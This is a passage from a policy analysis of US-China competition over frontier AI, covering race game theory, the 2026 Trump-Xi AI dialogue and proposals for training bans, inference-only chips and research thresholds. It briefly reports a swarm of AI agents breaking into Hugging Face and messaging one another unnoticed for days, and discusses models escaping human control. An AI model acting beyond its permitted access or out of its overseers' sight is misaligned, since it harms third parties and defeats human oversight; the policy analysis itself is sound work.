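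The same belief makes losing control more frightening, since an AI that could defeat a nuclear power could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive advantage would probably also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when they would be hardest to control. Even if developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

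This argument weakens the case for racing, but it does not remove the need for trust. In one of its examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government concerned only with national survival would then build superintelligence, unless it could become confident that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent.

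Katzke and Futerman also argue that imperfect verification would be enough, because a mutual race is so much worse than mutual restraint. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race 1, while racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone 0. A country should then slow if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 9, the country would have to be more than 50 percent sure, even though a mutual race would be just as bad. The argument therefore depends heavily on how a country fares when it races alone. A country racing in secret against a rival that had really stopped would have less reason to hurry and, until somebody noticed, less reason to fear an attack. The dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe seem greatest when both sides race, which supports their claim about verification less than danger to a lone racer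 would.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine several of these factors. Each country pauses or races towards superintelligence, and a win by a racing country carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the cost of catastrophe, *C*, against the value of a safe win. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

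| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Stag hunt: both pause or both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both limits. Unequal countries can also end up in a situation that neither simple game contains. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved the same way. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its only real chance. Reassuring the laggard about the leader's intentions would not help, since it races because the leader has paused. It would need some other reason to stop. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares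 other technical discoveries in return, and find that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself.

Roussel and colleagues use "pause" in an unusual way. In their model, if both countries pause, one still wins, but with maximum safety. The result therefore supports careful pacing more directly than a permanent halt. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. As evidence that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but provide little evidence of how governments would weigh losing control against losing to a rival.

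### Do real countries play these games?

The payoffs in these models are beliefs, and the rivals may not share them. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, starts from the premise that the United States and China are both accelerating despite acknowledging the possibility of catastrophe, and explains this as a game of preemption, in which waiting is risky because the other side may move first. Rendall and colleagues doubt the premise. In their view, China does not clearly speak or act as if it were racing to superintelligence, and the story of a race comes largely from American sources, including lobbying by technology companies. They point out that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip exports to China, which a government set on winning such a race would hardly do. (What officials have said about an agreement is a separate body of evidence.)

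The two countries may want different things. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on frontier models while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. Their model combines the rewards of development and adoption, so it cannot represent a rival that is content to come second in one if it comes first in the other.

The value of winning is also uncertain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, winning is worth less and a stag hunt becomes more likely. But repeated claims that a rival is racing, even false ones, could start a race by convincing a government that the rival is too unlikely to slow down for its own slowdown to make sense.

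Governments also lack a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an American party in power faces a presidential election every four years and may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. The American laboratories also largely set their own pace, although Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct what companies do. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60 hours a week, with the stated aim of winning the race to AGI. A company keeps much of the profit from being first but bears only a small part of the damage from a disaster, so it may be in a prisoner's dilemma even when its country is in a stag hunt.

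The two-player model is also too optimistic because several companies are racing inside each country. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that extra competitors usually mean less caution, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the least careful developer may determine what happens to everyone. A government can change its companies' incentives by binding them all to the same rules, but no one can bind the great powers this way. Companies that tried to agree on such rules among themselves could face antitrust problems.

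Governments hesitate to regulate AI companies because they fear falling behind foreign rivals, an argument the Trump administration has made. But a foreign government that sees American companies racing one another has little reason to believe that the United States is willing to slow down, even if many people in Washington are.

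## How willing are the United States and China to agree?

Neither government has offered to slow frontier AI. American leaders have said that they will not. Chinese leaders want AI to stay under human control but have not said whether that could mean developing it more slowly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and in November Trump announced "joint guardrails" without explaining what they would be.

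### The American position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks, gave the clearest refusal on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, points out that this argument depends on what China does. The argument would no longer apply if China agreed to pause, and Bessent would need another reason to refuse.

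Trump has another reason. Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the visit he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he puts the American lead at a year or more and says that a country in the lead should not open its work to the other side. (That is longer than either IFP or Epoch AI estimates.)

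Bessent describes something like the stag hunt from the previous section, while Trump sounds more like a player in the prisoner's dilemma. Assurances from Beijing might change Bessent's answer but would do little to change Trump's.

Bessent was also predicting what China would do, not reporting a Chinese refusal. In its published accounts of the September summit, China neither offers a pause nor rules one out.

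The administration has been more willing to limit the use of particular models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone who was not a US national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers for weeks. OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, calls the arrangement effectively a secret licensing system. These actions show that the administration will interfere with leading US companies when it sees a security threat. But they limited who could use finished models and did not cap the training of new ones.

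In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But people can believe that and still not want China to catch up, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a joint slowdown and even weaker evidence of support for a unilateral one.

The midterm elections in November put more pressure on Trump. Voters in both parties showed they opposed unlimited data center construction, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised Beijing. Even if he wanted a formal treaty, it would need two thirds of the Senate, and therefore votes from both parties.

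### The Chinese position

Xi's position has barely changed between meetings. At the White House on September 24, he said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that both countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He added that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a complaint about American technology controls.

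Nobody in either government objects to human control of AI, partly because endorsing it commits them to little. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses. A government could sincerely support human control and still think its present pace of AI development is safe.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, was more specific and set two conditions for talks in a post around the start of September. Many observers took the post as a statement of Beijing's terms. The two sides must first separate real security threats from mere technological competition. The United States must then prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked why Washington did not investigate American developers, publish the rules it used and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict its models.

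The Center for American Progress is too generous in considering the second condition mostly met already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers. But the audits do not begin until January 2028, and in September the federal rules for releasing new models were still secret, as CCTV had complained. The think tank is more convincing when it points out that the federal system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do.

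Chinese writers have also questioned Anthropic's motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University's AI governance center in Shanghai, points out that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares on June 1 and published *When AI builds itself* three days later. A pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and so protect Anthropic's lead. The researchers also doubt that the company could be a neutral sponsor of an international pause. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

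Much of this criticism originated in the United States. The Fudan researchers quote Trump's adviser David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open models, and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who think the company exaggerates how close self-improving AI is. The Fudan researchers also object that laboratories can train models in secret, that new models arrive faster than diplomats can negotiate, and that thousands of smaller developers would fall outside any deal. They conclude that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. Their paper is university research, not government policy, but it suggests that Beijing would be suspicious of a slowdown proposed by an American company, however good the technical case for it.

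Other Chinese scholars are more hopeful about limited cooperation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two countries can work together on safety while they compete. Another Chinese expert, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower projects, such as technical exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and an agreed vocabulary.

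Beijing has taken one step towards restricting AI itself. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Like the American order against Anthropic, the draft would limit who gets a technology but would not slow its development. It could also help a Chinese company stay ahead of foreign imitators.

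### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington saw the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them as another way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been.

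Later in 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. More than two years passed without another official dialogue.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought the two sides might agree on definitions of a few basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that laboratories in both countries should police themselves.

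The September summit produced two agreements on AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two steps in almost the same words. It also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that does not appear in China's English-language list.

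The two governments planned the next exchange for November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted this as the presidents' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, so the governments may never have planned a separate working session that month. Shortly before that meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange would be more useful than a general discussion of risks, because testers would have to say which dangers they look for.

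Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that humans must stay in control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls despite Chinese objections.

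The next day, in Washington, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore create joint guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

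Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to global rules but not to a bargain between the two leading powers. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), similarly believes that Washington wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. If so, the guardrails could cover misuse and accidents but would probably not include any limit that narrowed the American lead.

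### Why these steps are not arms control

War on the Rocks (2026), an American defense publication, classes the steps that Trump and Xi agreed on as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and avoid a conflict neither wants. Arms control limits what a country may build, own or deploy, and usually includes a way to check compliance. The agreed steps do neither, and they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two.

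The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The hotline removed no missiles, but the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

An AI incident channel could work similarly. Suppose a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably assume that the US government had ordered it. US officials could use the channel to quickly warn them that a test had gone wrong and explain how to block the agents. Chinese officials would still have to believe the warning, and US officials would have to learn of the accident in time to send it. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days before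 the company understood what they were doing.

AI can also mislead officials handling a crisis. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A faster way to check such a report with the other side would be valuable even if neither country agreed to slow AI development.

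Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on because they demand little of either side, which also makes them easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The Center for American Progress, which supports an AI hotline, admits that earlier emergency lines between Washington and Beijing have a mixed record.

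The channel does not solve the cheating problem described in the previous section, because governments choose which accidents to report, and one that was secretly training a stronger model would not disclose it. But the dialogue could make a later agreement more likely. If Chinese officials described failures that American models also have, American officials might think China more likely to slow. That would help if each country prefers to slow when the other does (a stag hunt), but not if each prefers to race whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma).

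### Is self-interest enough?

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, doubts that the two countries can agree on enforceable limits at present. It argues that the United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses, so it has no reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights and training processes. Chatham House therefore expects serious international rules only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than coordinating.

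The first part of this argument overlooks that American law can control American laboratories but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of a model. If the danger crosses borders, the United States does have a reason to want a treaty. Chatham House also wrote before the September summit, and it described an administration that preferred to shield the industry from any regulation. That description no longer fits, because the government has taken models off the market and signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies in the White House Accord.

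Its point about China is stronger, but it applies only to inspections that expose a company's secrets. Checks on chips or data centers might reveal less. Beijing's position is also somewhat inconsistent, because CCTV has demanded third-party audits of American developers. If Washington agreed to those audits, it could reasonably ask for the same in China.

The Center for American Progress thinks the two governments can have serious talks about pacing without trusting each other, as long as both understand how bad a loss of control would be. Its argument relies heavily on the Communist Party's interest in staying in power. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the party, and Chinese leaders probably see a rushed American model as the most likely source of one.

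That motive gives Beijing a good reason to ask what American companies are doing, but a weaker reason to slow its own. If Chinese leaders believe they have their own laboratories under control, their self-interest favors American restraint, which is roughly what CCTV demanded. Trump, in turn, seems to see calls to slow down as attempts to take away the American lead. Self-interest would produce a mutual slowdown only if each government believed that its own companies might also lose control. Little that either president has said about his own country's laboratories suggests that he believes this.

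*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) goes further than the Center for American Progress and argues that enforceable limits are possible without trust. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. They would slow specified work when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a general speed limit. Inspectors would need to catch only enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk. The arithmetic in the previous section supports this, provided that inspectors catch a cheater before it gains a lasting head start.

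The September summit was a partial test of the think tank's approach. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results beforehand, while warning that nobody should expect a treaty:

| Proposal | Announced result |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in principle |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, due to continue in November, with no mention of pacing |
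| A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control | None |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | None; each government published its own account |

The two governments accepted the proposal that required the least of them and left out every reference to pacing. So far, the Center for American Progress looks right that distrustful rivals can talk about AI risk, and Chatham House that they will not yet accept limits. These views conflict less than they appear to, because the first is mainly about starting talks and the second about what talks can achieve.

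They differ more about what should happen next. If Chatham House is right, the dialogue will continue without binding limits until something much worse than the Hugging Face incident occurs. Its prediction would be proved wrong if both countries accepted an enforceable limit on development before any such disaster, or if both governments recognized that a disaster had occurred and still no serious rules followed. The second test is hard to apply because one can always say afterwards that the crisis was not bad enough.

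The Center for American Progress argues that better evidence of the danger should bring the two governments closer to discussing the pace of AI development. It recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and answer their questions. If both governments came to accept that their own models could escape control but still refused to discuss slowing down, the argument would have failed. A shared definition of a genuine security threat would be early evidence for it, particularly since CCTV listed that as China's first condition. Written guardrails that restricted even one kind of automated AI research would be much stronger evidence.

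## What would a global agreement restrict, and when would it end?

Trump has not said what his "joint guardrails" would contain, but researchers have worked out several kinds of restriction that he and Xi could adopt. A draft treaty would ban large training runs. Another plan would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models, and a third would restrict automated AI research only once it became dangerous. All three would let people keep using existing AI, but they differ on how much AI could improve and how the restrictions would end.

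### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could admit other states later. The coalition would try to bring in nearly every country, because any country outside it could continue the AI development that members had stopped.

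The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest runs of 2025 probably used a hundred times the limit. Besides stopping the next frontier model, the ban would therefore prevent companies that are behind today from training models as large as those their competitors already have.

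Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. They use the older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in November 2026 could match one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier, when they published the draft. That is not far below the compute used to train R1. The coalition could change the limits later.

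Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. The coalition would also have to find existing chips, and inspectors would check how owners use larger clusters.

A government that wanted to cheat would hide more than 16 chips. A thousand H100s, worth about $31 million, could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. *Is a pause enforceable?*, published in July 2026, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s, so the ban is probably stricter than inspectors could enforce against a determined state. This would matter little if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP were still far from superintelligence, but such models get closer to it as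 algorithms improve.

The treaty would therefore restrict research too, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. It would cover work on algorithms that leads towards superintelligence, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Other approaches to AI might need few specialized chips. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those.

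Governments would have to enforce limits on research by monitoring the people who can do it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Developers of medium-sized models would be allowed to use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules.

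People could keep using today's models, including the strongest. Companies could still develop narrow systems that do one job, such as driving a car. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits of better AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The last point is only partly right, because American companies could not extend their lead but would still own the best models and most of the chips to run them on.

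The treaty would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add restrictions as political support grew. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would fit the first stage.

Critics object to the monitoring. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak said on a panel in November 2026 that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for chips, because few private individuals own half a million dollars' worth of them. The objection is more serious for the research limits, under which governments would watch scientists and judge their ideas. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. But that comparison assumes superintelligence is close, and if it is decades away, people would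 live with the monitoring for a long time before it protected them from anything.

A technical objection is harder to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that extra inference can replace training. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit, in a model that reasons for longer or tries many answers.

Scher and colleagues partly anticipated this. In November 2025, they wrote that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development, because governments would otherwise have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. AI now does a large share of the research at some leading laboratories, so a government adopting the draft today might already need those inference controls. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025),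 another MIRI paper, treats limits on training, post-training and inference as separate tools, and notes that limits on training matter less once dangerous models exist.

### A pause built into the chips

Under a "hardwired pause", factories would stop making AI chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The pause would last perhaps ten years, and it would rely more on the chips' limits than on their owners' promises. More than two dozen researchers proposed it in a working paper in October 2026, and two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus.

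Training runs examples forward through the network, then works backward from the errors to calculate how to change each weight. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training every chip must share its results with the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips have to work as one machine. Inference needs only the forward calculation and much less traffic between chips. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs, and its makers could also limit it to approved models. Holliday says this would prevent both people and AIs from using the chip for training.

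The most extreme version has the model's weights etched into the silicon. *Hardwired*, an article on the Toronto startup Taalas, describes the HC1, a chip that can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. General-purpose chips use most of their energy moving data, and the HC1 avoids much of this because its weights never move. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 8 billion weights, and at the same density a model with a trillion would need about 125 such chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, some of them at the chipmaker Cambricon, presents another hardwired chip, so Beijing would not have to depend on American designs.

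Few customers want a chip with a single model etched into it, because developers keep releasing better models. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause would make such chips more attractive, since the model would stay current for years. An etched model would also be harder to fix, because its owners might have to replace the hardware if researchers found a dangerous flaw.

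It may be difficult to design a chip that is good at inference but useless for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of the idea as medium, with a timescale of one to four years. It warns that owners could probably adapt some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort.

Post-training creates another loophole. Developers could use new inference-only chips to generate the outputs they reward or penalize, and a much smaller number of old chips to adjust the weights. If the new chips could run only approved models, they could not run the adjusted version, so this restriction may matter more than the chips' inability to perform training operations.

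The old chips would remain a problem for several years. Governments would first have to register nearly all of them, and Fithian thinks sales and tax records would reveal most. Owners would then be allowed to use them only for inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests ways to enforce this, such as slowing the connections between servers so much that they could not train a large model together. As factories produced more inference-only chips, owners would retire the old ones. Some could stay in use in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would openly declare what they were training.

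Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think such a pause could last a decade or more because cheating would take so much equipment. Each of ASML's most advanced lithography machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML buys their mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. To go well beyond Astra, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were serving customers. According to Fithian, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

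They add that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A run that needs 500,000 chips today would need only about eight after ten years if its compute requirement fell by two-thirds each year. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. But for the run still to need 10,000 chips after a decade, efficiency could improve by no more than about 48 percent a year. Their article proposes no limits on research into algorithms, and without any, ten years looks optimistic.

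AI companies could keep selling access to their existing models, which would limit the immediate cost. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth from a pause in training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Investors were more worried. On the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent, Intel's fell 6 percent, and those of SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11 percent.

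Chipmakers would lose more under a hardwired pause than under a simple ban on training, because they would have to stop making some of their most valuable products. Owners of old chips would lose money too. At about $31,000 for each H100, the chips in the largest known AI data center would have cost up to $47 billion. The loss would be much smaller if owners retired them gradually, because chips wear out and become outdated anyway. The delay in cures and other benefits could be a far larger loss. On the simplest assumptions used earlier for a one-year delay, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

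A pause could also protect the companies that are already ahead. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, says that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market after a freeze. He estimates that the institute's own model is six months behind the best. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. The MIRI treaty carries the same risk, because smaller companies could not legally catch up.

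Similar problems would arise between countries. A freeze would preserve the American lead in models and shift competition to inference, where the United States has far more chips. Beijing might reasonably ask for more inference chips, or for access to American models, before it agreed to stop training its own.

The researchers studied only a pause that both countries want, provided each can check on the other. Fithian thinks other governments could withhold equipment to slow a superpower that refused, but that this would be much harder than reaching an agreement. Holliday says political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan.

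### Thresholds for automated research

IFP's version of pacing would restrict nothing until a company's automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. The company would then move chips and staff out of that research, and could use them to serve more customers or build applications like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its safety work could include strengthening society's defenses as well as improving the models themselves. People might therefore get more use out of existing AI than they would without the slowdown.

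IFP does not say where the thresholds should be, and it would be hard to tell whether a company had crossed one. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speedup was too uncertain to show with confidence whether the company would have crossed a threshold set at a doubling. Companies also hold most of the evidence and would have commercial reasons to argue that they were still below the threshold.

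Many of IFP's 23 recommendations are therefore preparations. It wants companies to report publicly how far they have automated their research, and it asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. It also wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the two countries could already check compliance with limits on development by placing inspectors in each other's laboratories.

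The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports a slowdown, has suggested specific limits, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines. One would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Another would impose a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research. A third would cap the risk that each company creates at 1 percent a month.

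An inspector could in principle measure how a company divides its compute, but nobody can reliably measure a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that risk assessments are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. A cap of 1 percent a month is also less cautious than it sounds, since it allows a risk of about 11 percent over a year.

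Reserving a fixed share of compute for inference would still leave a gap, because AI research done by existing models would count as inference unless the rules covered what the models were doing. It might also be hard to tell safety research from capability research, because a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and they worry particularly about governments regulating badly. They favor measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turned out to be fairly safe. They also want to target only serious and irreversible harms, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI or putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. The MIRI treaty would not be low-regret, because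 it would stop valuable work immediately whether or not the danger was real.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a company might pass a threshold before anyone noticed. The choice between the two plans depends largely on how much warning there will be. Governments could measure and respond to an acceleration in AI research that took several years, but they would need to have the limits in place already if it took only a few weeks.

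### How would a slowdown end?

The simplest way to end a pause is to set a date. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Everyone can tell when a date arrives, but AI may not be safe by then. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also points out that because compute keeps growing during the pause, a country advancing in secret would need less time to pass the frozen frontier in the later years, leaving its rival less time to react.

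An agreement could instead last until certain conditions are met. NPR reported that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze with China that lasts until both governments can ensure that AI will not escape human control. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, though they leave the details open. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, but each could prolong the pause.

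Conditions like these can work only if both governments can tell when they have been met, using evidence that neither controls. Agreement among researchers is a poor test because each government could fund or promote the scientists who gave the answer it wanted. It must also be possible to meet the conditions without breaking the agreement, but the only way to prove that an alignment method works on stronger models might be to build one. Scientific preserves could help, as long as the models inside them did not become dangerous.

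*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, avoided part of this problem. Companies would pause when one of them found dangerous capabilities in a model, and resume once that model met agreed safety thresholds. Researchers would be testing an existing model, although meeting the thresholds would not prove that the next model was safe.

Somebody also has to decide whether the conditions have been met. The MIRI treaty's council would start with two members. If both had to agree to end the restrictions, either could keep them in place indefinitely, but if either could end them alone, the treaty would be little stronger than a voluntary promise.

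A possible compromise is to fix the length of the first period of restrictions and set up a new organization at the start. Countries could withdraw during that period only in extraordinary circumstances, and when it ended, the organization would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. This would let governments reach an agreement before anyone knows what safe superintelligence looks like, but they would have to settle in advance what happens if the organization cannot reach a decision. Countries that want to resume development could stall the decision if the restrictions lapse by default, and countries that benefit from the pause could stall it if the restrictions continue. The agreement would also need to define extraordinary circumstances clearly. Discovering a secret training project would presumably qualify, but a government that wanted to withdraw could claim to suspect one.

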